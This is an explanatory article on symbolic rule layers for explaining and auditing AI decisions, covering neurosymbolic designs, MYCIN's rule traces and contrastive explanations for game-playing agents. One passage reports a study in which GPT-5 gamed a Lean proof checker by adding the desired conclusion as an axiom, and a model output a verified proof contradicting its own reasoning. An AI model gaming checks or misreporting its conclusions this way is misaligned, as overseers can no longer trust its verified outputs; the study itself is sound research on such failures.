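# Symbolic rule layers between people and learning systems

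## What a symbolic layer between people and a learning system is

A symbolic layer is a set of explicit rules and named concepts that stands between people and a learned model. A learned model is a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Some layers describe the model's decisions in words people already use. Others block certain outputs before they take effect, or make the decision themselves and use the model only to identify the facts. Systems that combine explicit rules with a learned model are called neurosymbolic. The rule-based part is older. Expert systems of the 1970s consisted almost entirely of rules, and MYCIN, a medical program, could list the rules behind its advice.

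A symbolic layer is attractive mostly because it keeps a record of how a decision was made. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) argue in *Neurosymbolic AI* that explicit symbols let people trace and audit a decision through its inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. They think the usual tools for explaining neural networks, such as maps that highlight the influential parts of an image, help developers but mean little to end users. How much a given layer helps people trace and audit decisions depends on its place in the system and the inputs it receives.

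### A refund rule in three lines

Suppose an airline wants to automate refunds. It could train a network on a few hundred thousand old cases. Given a new email, the network returns a number, say 0.83, and the airline pays whenever the number exceeds 0.5. Whatever the network has picked up about cancellations lies spread over millions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody can point to the ones that hold the policy. Or the airline could write the policy down:

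- Rule: if the airline cancels a flight and the passenger does not accept a replacement, the airline owes a refund.
- Facts: the airline cancelled Ms Okafor's flight, and she did not accept a replacement.
- Conclusion: the airline owes Ms Okafor a refund.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, describes symbolic systems and neural networks as two ways of compressing the world. A symbolic system forces each input into a vocabulary that someone fixed in advance. A network compresses it into patterns learned in training, which have no sharp boundaries between them. Networks suit questions of degree and resemblance, such as whether an irritated email amounts to turning down a replacement. Symbolic systems suit questions with exact answers, such as whether a refund follows from the policy.

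"The airline cancelled the flight" is a predicate, a named statement that is true or false of a situation. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, give the two standard languages for combining such statements. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds variables and phrases like "for every", so that one line covers all passengers:

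for every passenger x: Cancelled(x) ∧ ¬Accepted(x) → Refund(x)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". Turning the English policy into this line is formalization.

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements is consistent and what follows from it. To test the conclusion, the solver adds its opposite, "the airline does not owe Ms Okafor a refund", and looks for a way to make all the statements true together. No such way exists, so the conclusion follows. Without the fact about the replacement, the statements can all be true whether or not the airline owes her a refund, so the solver reports that the matter is open. It reports the same for a passenger who did accept a replacement, because the rule gives a condition for paying and none for refusing. A clerk would read "only if" into the rule without noticing, but for a solver somebody has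 to write that condition down.

The solver also needs facts. Grounding links a predicate to the data or text that determines whether it is true. Here, a language model might read Ms Okafor's email and return "Accepted: false". This step brings back the learned model, along with its errors. If the model gets each of the two predicates right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The solver can't improve that figure, even though its logic is flawless.

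### Four places to put the layer

The least intrusive arrangement leaves the decision with the network and explains it afterwards. A separate program studies the network's decisions and builds rules or a decision tree that reproduce them as closely as it can. Ms Okafor sees a rule and the facts that triggered it, but not how the network actually decided, because the rule belongs to a second model fitted to the first. That second model can match the network less closely after the airline retrains it. Yang makes a more basic objection to after-the-fact methods, that the explanation arrives only once the output, and any harm in it, already exists.

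A filter on actions works earlier, before an action is carried out. If the airline's AI agent proposes to refund $4,000 on a $400 ticket, a rule that caps refunds at the ticket price blocks the payment or reduces it. In research on agents that learn by trial and error, this is called shielding. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) contrasts shielding, which enforces compliance, with penalising bad behaviour during training, which encourages compliance but lets the model trade it off against other goals. People can see the proposed action, the rule and the verdict, but not why the model proposed the action. The filter also guarantees only compliance with the rule as written, and only if it has correct information about the ticket.

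When the output is a sentence, the layer can check it before a customer relies on it. Suppose a chatbot writes that Ms Okafor has 90 days to claim. A program translates the sentence into predicates, and a solver compares them with the policy. Amazon's logic checks on chatbot answers work roughly this way, using language models to translate the policy as well as the answer. The user sees a verdict and the rule behind it, but not how the chatbot arrived at 90 days. The translation may also be hidden, which is more dangerous because, if it is wrong, the solver has checked a different sentence from the one the customer read.

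Finally, the rules can make the decision, while the learned model only supplies facts. *Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti, 2025) describes an office safety robot called HanS that works this way. A network identifies the objects in the camera image, for instance an electric heater and a pile of books. A program computes their relative positions and adds background facts from a database, such as that paper is flammable. Rules that the team took from fire wardens' checklists and wrote in first-order logic then flag a flammable object touching an ignition source. A warden can follow every step from "heater" and "books" to "fire hazard", but not how the network recognized the heater. Yang sketches the same arrangement for customer refunds, with a checkpoint where a person can inspect and change the refund amount.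 Later steps use that amount, so changing it changes what the customer gets.

Research has moved towards these mixed designs. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025. Of these, 123 were hybrids of network and rules, 79 extracted rules from a trained network, and 71 injected rules during training. Injection may well improve the network, but if the rules remain only as an influence on its weights, people cannot consult them while it runs, so the rules do not form a layer between people and the model.

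### Traceable, auditable, faithful

A decision is traceable if someone can later list the rules and facts that led to it, called the rule trace. It is auditable if the record also lets an outsider re-run the decision and check it. Stan and colleagues include rule paths, reports of violated constraints and links to versions among the minimum records required for oversight. If an airline keeps every rule trace but overwrites its policy file each month, its decisions are traceable but not auditable, because no outsider can re-run them.

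In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. Many explanations are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think these may be the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

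The refund desk can produce such an explanation even when all its documents are correct. Suppose the network has learned to refuse people who write in broken English, because such people rarely got paid in the old cases. Ms Okafor writes in broken English, and her claim arrived on day 31, one day past the policy's limit. After the network refuses her, the explaining program finds the limit and the date and prints both. Both are correct, but the date didn't cause the refusal. The network would have refused her even if she had written on day 5. An auditor can discover this only by changing the date and running the network again to see whether the answer changes, because applying the rule to the actual date also gives a refusal.

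Experiments have found something close to this. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic puzzles in English to two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each puzzle into Lean, a language whose checker verifies proofs mechanically, and then prove the answer. When one model did both steps in a single pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating. They used a language model as a judge, and it rated the translation faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers. They use "faithful" in a narrower sense, for a translation that keeps the meaning of the English.

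Separating translation from proof made things worse. Even with the translation locked before the proof began, GPT-5 added new axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. The team classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the desired conclusion itself. Lean correctly accepts such a proof, since any statement follows from itself. Comparing the two stages reveals the added axioms but not a bad translation made at the start, where DeepSeek-R1's errors tended to occur. In one single-pass run, a question about a design *by* Max became a question about a design that Max *adores*. The model's reasoning text had settled on "uncertain", yet it output a checked proof of "true", and the judge missed the switch. A reader could inspect every line of that proof without learning what the model had concluded in its reasoning.

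A layer that makes the decision itself can better explain its decisions, because its trace records the computation that produced the verdict. As Marra and colleagues point out, such a trace is faithful to the symbolic step but doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) divides an auditor's questions along the same line. The process rules show why the system took a particular step at a particular point, and the validation record shows whether it respected the constraints. It is harder to determine what evidence the language model weighed, because the model's own account may be a reconstruction after the fact. There is also no agreed way to find out. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on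 stand-in tests, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

### Why put symbols there at all

The fullest statement of the case comes from Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Many powerful AI systems learn their own internal representations, which people cannot read.
2. People still need to advise these systems and ask them for reasons, especially in domains that people designed and know explicitly.
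3. Without shared symbols, either people learn to read the machine's internals, or both sides trade raw data such as images, video and recorded movements.
4. Making people adapt to the machine is a poor way to design the future, and raw data puts an intolerable mental load on them once a task involves many steps and explicit knowledge.
5. Abstractions that a machine develops for its own efficiency need not match human ones, so the shared symbols must be ones that already mean something to people.

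An AI system should therefore maintain a symbolic interface, however it works internally. Kambhampati and colleagues do not require all communication to go through this interface, and they leave open whether machines need symbols for their own reasoning.

The argument relies heavily on the claim about mental load, which is asserted without measurement. Scaraggi and colleagues, who restate the argument for 2026, cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The analysis is good evidence that collaboration often goes badly, but it provides no evidence that symbols would fix it.

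The list of alternatives is also out of date, because language models now give reasons and take advice in ordinary English, which is neither raw data nor a machine's internals. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* argues that natural language is informal and ambiguous, so the shared language should be formal logic. The "only if" missing from the refund rule shows why formal logic is useful, but most passengers and many clerks cannot read the formula. Sheth and colleagues consider the need to learn formal logic a serious barrier for end users, and prefer knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things.

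Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, dispute the last premise. They argue that if machines use different concepts from ours, familiar words will mislabel what they do, and people should coin new ones. They point to work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Kambhampati and colleagues had already said that they expect any starting vocabulary to be incomplete and that a superhuman system might have to teach people concepts. The two groups disagree about whether to begin with existing words. Those words are adequate for a refund policy, because people wrote the policy in them, but they seem much less adequate for explaining a chess engine's moves.

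In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of what symbols are for. His Compression Principle holds that every computational model simplifies reality, and that explicit symbolic reasoning compensates for what the simplification left out. Early computers and human minds could hold only small models, so they needed a lot of this reasoning. Large learned models leave out much less, so they need less of it. People still think with small symbolic models, which is the basis for Sun's slogan, "Symbols are interfaces."

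The running example is a traffic light. It reduces speeds, distances, weather and drivers' intentions to one of three colours, which a driver can act on at once. Self-driving cars that track each other continuously might not need the light, but it stays because pedestrians cannot inspect what hundreds of cars have computed and a city cannot legislate about the inside of a neural network.

The part of this argument about machines is open to dispute. Marra and colleagues observe that solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers are already central to how developers train and run the strongest current models, so symbols do not seem to be disappearing from the way these systems work. But Sun's case for the interface depends only on the premise about people.

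Celino and colleagues distinguish three jobs an interface can do. *Sharing* knowledge means having a common model of the subject, so that everyone at the airline agrees whether a flight that left nine hours late counts as cancelled. *Exchanging* knowledge means getting information across intact, with the passenger's facts going one way and the verdict coming back. *Governing* knowledge covers the roles, processes and rules that regulate the other two jobs, such as who may edit the refund rule, who may override it and who keeps the log. They rated six applications, largely drawn from their own projects, on how well existing methods cover each job. The ratings for sharing were good. Only one application, a scenario about reproducible records and trust between organisations, rated high on governing, which they identify as the area most in need of work. Auditing falls mainly under governing,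 so a layer can have an excellent vocabulary and still give an auditor nothing to check.

### What the symbols drop

The main objection to all this comes from Sun's own article. When two different situations get the same symbolic description, the difference between them is lost, and "no amount of reasoning can reconstruct information that was never represented".

Let α(s) be the list of true and false values that the layer assigns to a situation s. If α(s) = α(t), then any set of rules receives the same input for s and t and must return the same verdict. For example, Mr Haas accepted a replacement flight because it suited him, while Ms Lind accepted one because a gate agent wrongly told her that the airline never pays refunds. The layer records both as "Accepted: true", so neither a better solver nor a longer chain of inference would help Ms Lind.

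This is in tension with the Compression Principle, under which reasoning compensates for omitted information. Both can be true only if the principle applies just to information that the recorded facts and the rules jointly imply, such as a refund that nobody had entered, since reasoning cannot restore a distinction that the vocabulary never made.

A new predicate, say Misinformed(x), can restore it. Kambhampati and colleagues call this vocabulary expansion and treat it as a permanent task, since somebody has to notice the gap first. Each new predicate also needs its own grounding. If each predicate is 95% accurate and errors are independent, as assumed earlier, a verdict that depends on twenty predicates has all of them right only 36% of the time. Some omissions are deliberate. A refund rule with no predicate for how well the passenger speaks English cannot discriminate on it directly, which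 is a good reason to let the rule decide.

If the network decides and the symbols only explain, the loss is different, because the network may act on a distinction that the explanation has no word for. Sun writes that explanations need not reproduce every internal computation, since their purpose is communication, and that a useful one enables people to understand, predict and trust the system. This is reasonable if he means only that explanations can leave out detail. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that every interpretation loses information, and they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as pass or fail. But Sun also writes that symbolic artifacts, including explanations, need not mirror the internal computation at all, and by that standard Ms Okafor's 30-day explanation is acceptable. It is clear and she will probably believe it, but it will also lead her to predict, wrongly, that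 an earlier claim would have succeeded.

An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it accurately describes how the system works either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the correct answers would come with better-looking explanations, but every highlight would misrepresent how the system works.

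Sun's position is much stronger for specifications than for explanations. A specification such as "Never pay more than the ticket price" restricts behaviour, so anyone can check payments against it without knowing what happened inside the network. An explanation such as "We refused you because you were late" is a claim about a cause, and it is false if lateness played no part in the refusal. His traffic light is a specification, since it protects the pedestrian by requiring cars to stop at red, whatever they have computed about the junction.

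## MYCIN: a medical program that could say why

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. Specialists in infectious disease supplied the medical knowledge, and the group wrote it as if-then rules, 200 in the original version and almost 500 by 1978. The program learned nothing from data. Much of the belief that rules make decisions transparent goes back to MYCIN and the programs modelled on it. Allen Newell calls MYCIN the granddaddy of expert systems in his foreword to the project's own retrospective, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* by Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984).

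Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical rule, which in plainer English runs:

- If the organism is gram-negative (a dye test sorts bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative),
- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in oxygen,
- then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

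MYCIN stored the rule as LISP code and assembled an English version from templates, so doctors could read the rule the program actually ran.

### From a goal to a question

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining: it started from the conclusion it had to reach and worked back to the facts it needed. A consultation began roughly like this:

1. The top rule said to find the best drugs if some organism required treatment. MYCIN therefore had to establish whether any organism did.
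2. It looked up the rules that could settle this. Rule 090 said that an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. Now MYCIN had to establish whether the organism was significant.
3. Five rules dealt with significance. According to Rule 038, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. So MYCIN needed to know where the sample came from.
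4. No rule could work that out, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

The answer settled the condition in Rule 038. MYCIN then tried the other rules on significance, because it gathered all the evidence for and against a conclusion before moving on. For laboratory results, it instead asked the doctor first and used rules only if the doctor didn't know.

### Adding up weak evidence

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so every fact and every rule carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Suppose MYCIN is certain that an organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly confident that it is a rod (0.8) and less confident that it is aerobic (0.6). The rule above needs all three, so MYCIN takes the lowest number and multiplies it by the rule's own:

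0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5. It removes half of the doubt that the first rule left. For two positive factors x and y, the combined value is x + y(1 − x), which here gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

A doctor can check this arithmetic, but the result is harder to interpret. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, admits that the numbers combined how likely a cause was with how much it mattered to treat for it. A doctor who saw 0.7 next to a bacterium couldn't tell whether it was probably there or just too dangerous to ignore. The chapter also concedes that the team's attempt to justify the method by probability theory was flawed. Weak evidence could also add up to a high score. Twenty rules that each contribute 0.2 bring the total to about 0.99, even if they all rest on the same underlying fact.

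In practice the method worked well enough to pick out a group of likely causes, and the advice did not depend on whether an expert had written 0.7 or 0.8. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which look similar but follow the laws of probability.

### Asking WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and that the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then shows Rule 037, under which these facts strongly suggest Enterobacteriaceae (0.8) if the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital. When the doctor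 types WHY again, MYCIN shows the next goal, which is to determine the organism's identity, and the rule that links the identity to the category.

HOW goes in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The WHY and HOW commands were fairly simple to implement. During a consultation, MYCIN recorded its goals as a tree, along with the rules it had tried for each goal and the reason any rule had failed. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. Doctors could also ask afterwards why MYCIN had rejected a diagnosis. It then searched for the rules that could have supported the diagnosis and reported what had blocked them.

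MYCIN's rules made the decision themselves, so these explanations were faithful. But they were only as good as the facts at the bottom of the tree, and the doctor had to make sure those facts were correct. The computer scientist John McCarthy once deliberately told MYCIN that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid. MYCIN accepted this because nobody had written a rule against it, and a rule trace does not show missing rules.

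### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN's advice was good. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, report a blinded test, first published in 1979, on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator would have prescribed it or considered it a reasonable alternative.

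| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by a majority of the evaluators (at least five of eight), out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
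| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN finished two ratings ahead of the best faculty member over ten cases. That lead is far too small to call it the better prescriber, but it clearly performed at the specialists' level. The evaluators disagreed with each other, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that a third of MYCIN's prescriptions were wrong. In one case it prescribed penicillin, as four evaluators would have done, but the other four rated the prescription unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well. The evaluators saw only prescriptions, so the test provides no evidence about whether WHY and HOW helped anyone.

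The team had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly mundane reasons. A consultation involved typing 50 or 60 answers, some of which other computers in the same building could have supplied. Doctors could not volunteer an important fact and had to wait for the program to ask for it. Hospitals did not have the machines that MYCIN ran on, and the program covered too few diseases to justify buying one. Funding for the medical side ended after three years. A survey of physicians had confirmed the team's view that doctors would not accept a program that couldn't explain itself, but good advice and explanations together were not enough to get doctors to use MYCIN.

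### The rule against tetracycline

William Clancey, a member of the team, built a tutoring program called GUIDON that drew on MYCIN's rules, and found that the explanations helped students surprisingly little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey argues that a trace shows which rules a program used but doesn't justify them.

His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want, so doctors should choose something else. MYCIN's rule contained only the child's age and the ban, not the reasoning that connects them. A student who asked the reason for the ban could get only the rule itself, translated into English. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule that pairs the drug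 carbenicillin with a second antibiotic but omits the reason, which is that the two work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can also judge when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, stained teeth are the less serious harm, and the doctor can decide to use tetracycline anyway. Clancey also describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally catch it. Unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Somebody who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of such cases, which are not covered by rules that record only the usual pattern.

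The order of conditions and rules raised a different problem. One rule treats alcoholism as evidence for certain bacteria, and it checks that the patient is over 17 before checking for alcoholism. The order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but here it keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The rule's author knew this, but nothing in the rule records it. MYCIN also tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the explanation was that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A student watching the questions could easily mistake this order for medical strategy and learn something false about how to diagnose meningitis, even though every line of the trace was true.

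The team decided against publishing the rules for doctors and students. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the rules left out causes, mixed the important conditions with ones that only set the context, and "are not readable as text, nor were they intended to be". People still cite MYCIN as an example of transparency, and it could show how it had applied its rules, which matters to an auditor. But a reader already needed to know a good deal of medicine to judge whether the rules were any good.

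### Writing down the reasons

MYCIN let the person writing a rule add a justification and references to the literature, but the program could only print this text. It could not use the justification to work out whether the rule applied to an unusual patient.

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which separated the strategy of diagnosis from the medical facts. One of its strategic rules is, in effect, that the program should pursue any unusual causes of a disease. A separate classification lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, including *Listeria*. Because the strategy was now explicit, rather than implicit in the order of conditions, NEOMYCIN could explain to a student why one question came before another.

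Justifications needed another layer. For MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis, a demonstration program related each piece of evidence to a step in the general course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program could explain that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences, but the reader still had to know that the bacterium normally lives in the mouth. Explanations of this kind have no natural stopping point, and the one for tetracycline soon reaches chemical bonding. Somebody therefore has to decide how much a given reader needs, and MYCIN had no information about who was asking.

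In 1983, William Swartout of MIT described a different approach, called XPLAIN. He wrote down causal facts about the heart drug digitalis and general principles of treatment, then had a program derive the advice-giving system from them, rather than adding reasons to finished rules. XPLAIN kept a record of the derivation, so it could trace a piece of advice back to the medical facts behind it. This keeps the reasons from being lost, provided that someone first writes down the facts and principles from which the system is derived.

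That work is slow. Converting MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who wrote them, just to establish what the conditions were for. Clancey reports that physicians very often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct, or came up with a reason so slowly that they had evidently not been using it. He thinks this is normal, because the intermediate steps are the same for every patient and an expert doesn't need to go through them each time. But it means that experts often have to construct a justification when asked, and may get it wrong. For example, medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, though the sign is still useful.

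Even rules without reasons attached took a lot of work to collect. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. The team tried to let experts enter their knowledge directly, but for complex subjects it still needed knowledge engineers, who interview experts and turn what they say into rules. It also considered having a program read journal articles, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules. Language models have since begun to do this work. When experts used different concepts, the best solution the team found was to put one person in charge of the whole rule base.

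Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) now thought a rule's justification should record what had gone wrong with the previous version in use and why the authors changed it. He had once regarded a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", since they were only the team's representation of what three doctors knew. If he could start again, he wrote, he would give medical students the program before building any tutor, and challenge them to find real cases where it failed and explain why.

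## Explaining a game-playing agent in the user's own words

MYCIN could answer WHY by printing the rules that had made the decision, but an agent that has learned to play a video game has no such rules. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) construct a few rules after the fact, in terms the user supplies, and use them to answer questions of the form "why not do this instead?" The answer is called a contrastive explanation, and the alternative the user proposes is called the foil.

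The main example is a modified version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game in which the agent has to reach a key. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user asks why it doesn't walk left instead of jumping, or attack the skull, an action the researchers added for illustration. The system replies that moving left fails because the condition "no skull on the left" is false, and that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. If the user's alternative is as good as the plan, the agent can switch to it.

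Earlier work on explaining plans assumed that the person and the machine already shared a vocabulary. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book from the same research group, that assumption is safe only if an expert specified the machine's model. Here the model can be a neural network or a game simulator. The system does not need to read the model, only to try actions in it and see what happens.

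### Turning screens into concepts

The user first lists concepts that seem to matter in the game, such as being on a ladder, holding the key or standing next to a skull. For each one, the system trains a classifier, a small learned model that takes a game state and returns true or false. The user can provide the training examples. The system can then describe any state s by the set of concepts that are true in it, written ℂ(s).

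From these descriptions it builds part of what the team calls a local symbolic approximation. This is a set of symbolic actions, each with conditions, effects and a cost, that matches the agent's model within some region, here the states near the plan and the foil. Take any state s in the region and any action a. Let T(s, a) be the next state according to the agent's model, and let a′ be the symbolic version of the action. Then:

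a′(ℂ(s)) = ℂ(T(s, a))

Translating the state into concepts and then applying the symbolic action gives the same result as applying the real action and then translating. The costs also have to match, and an action that fails in one model has to fail in the other. The symbolic goal is the set of concepts shared by all goal states in the region.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such an approximation always exists if the region and the set of actions are finite. However, they prove this by inventing a separate concept for every state, and the user's own vocabulary may not be rich enough to express the approximation. In practice, the system searches only for the condition or cost that answers the user's question instead of building the whole approximation.

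### Striking out conditions

An action's preconditions are the concepts that must all be true for it to work. To explain why moving left failed, the system looks for a precondition that was false at that moment:

1. It lists every concept that was false when the action failed. The list includes negations such as "no skull on the left", because the system adds the opposite of each concept to the vocabulary.
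2. It collects nearby states by taking short random walks from states in the plan and the foil.
3. It tries the action in each of them. Wherever the action works, it strikes out every candidate that is false there, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. It presents a surviving candidate as the explanation. If none survives, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

Here is the procedure on a small invented sample:

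| State | Moving left | No skull on the left | On the top platform | Holding the key | Next to a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | fails | false | false | false | false |
| A | works | true | true | false | true |
| B | fails | true | false | true | false |
| C | works | true | false | false | true |
| D | works | true | true | false | false |

In state A the agent can move left without the key, so "holding the key" is not a precondition. In state B a wall blocks the move. The system ignores B because an action can fail when any one of its preconditions is missing. State C rules out the top platform and state D rules out the ladder, which leaves the skull as the only candidate.

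If sampling had stopped after C, two candidates would have remained, and the basic version of the method may return either. The user might then have heard that moving left requires a ladder nearby.

### Putting a floor under the cost

Attacking the skull works, so the system has no failed precondition to report and must explain the problem in terms of cost. It defines the abstract cost of an action, given a set of concepts, as the action's lowest cost in any state where those concepts are all true. It estimates this minimum from sampled states for each step of the foil, then adds up the estimates. Once the total exceeds the cost of the plan, it has an explanation. To keep the explanation short, it tries one concept per step first and allows more only when necessary.

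The estimate is the lowest cost in a sample, so it can't be below the true minimum but may well be above it. "At least 500" could therefore be false if the random walks missed a lower-cost way to attack.

### How sure is the system?

Because the search works by elimination, one misread state can rule out the correct precondition. Suppose a classifier is right 99.7% of the time and its errors are independent. Over 100 states in which the action works, it has about a 26% chance of misreading the true precondition at least once. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the less accurate classifiers sometimes caused the search to discard the correct precondition and end up with no candidates.

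The team therefore switched to a version that keeps a probability for each candidate and drops it only below 1%. A candidate gains support whenever the action works and the concept is present, but the amount depends on how common the concept is. Let p be the share of nearby states in which it is true. If the candidate starts at 50% and the classifier makes no errors, its probability after n such states is:

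1 / (1 + pⁿ)

After ten observations, a concept that is true in half of all states reaches 99.9%, while one that is true in 99% of states reaches only about 53%, because it would probably have been true anyway. The formula assumes that a concept with no bearing on the action is as common in states where the action works as in other states.

The condition "no skull on the left" is true almost everywhere in the game. For the three foils on the first screen, the system's final confidence in the correct explanation was barely above 0.5, compared with 0.86 for a foil on the fourth screen. The search still chose correctly because it had eliminated every other candidate. A candidate's probability does not rise when others are eliminated, which is sensible as long as the real reason might be missing from the list. But the method also relies on someone setting a minimum confidence for showing an explanation,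 and a minimum of 0.6 would have hidden the three correct explanations for the first screen.

### Seven foils in two games

The computational tests covered these four foils and three more in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing. In another, the switch only lowered the cost of pushing, and in a third, pushing from pink cells had a higher cost. The search found the right precondition or cost for all seven foils. The classifiers averaged 99.7% accuracy in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 99.5% and 99.3% in the two Sokoban settings.

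The conditions were favourable, though. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers chose the concepts themselves, ten per screen, including the ones they needed. The Sokoban vocabulary was a better test because it came from 13 graduate students who played the game and described what seemed relevant. They produced 25 concepts for the switch and 38 for the pink cells. The researchers discarded four others they couldn't make sense of and wrote scripts to generate training examples for the rest, so the classifiers learned the researchers' interpretation of the students' words.

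### What the students preferred, and what they learned

In the first user study, 20 students saw a failed foil with two explanations and chose the more useful one. One explanation gave the missing precondition, and the other gave only the action that failed and the state in which it failed. Nineteen chose the explanation with the precondition. They rated the completeness of their chosen explanation at about 3.5 out of 5, and the few who commented generally wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked.

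Another 20 students compared the cost explanation with a plain list of what each step cost. The paper reports that 16 of them preferred the concepts in its main results, but 14 in its appendix. If students had no real preference, 16 or more would choose the concepts only about 0.6% of the time, but 14 or more would do so about 6% of the time, which is above the paper's 5% threshold.

The second study measured students' performance on the Sokoban variant with the compulsory switch. Any push with the switch off ended the attempt and brought up an explanation. One group saw the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The highlighted area included the switch.

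| | Missing precondition (23 students) | Saliency map (25 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The team had excluded 12 of the original 60 responses because those students didn't report looking at the explanation.

Unsurprisingly, people solve a puzzle faster once they know its hidden rule. The result is good evidence that a concept can convey such a rule better than a highlighted image, but the students were learning about the game rather than an agent's reasoning. The words were also not their own, since both groups had to study five given concepts and pass a quiz before playing.

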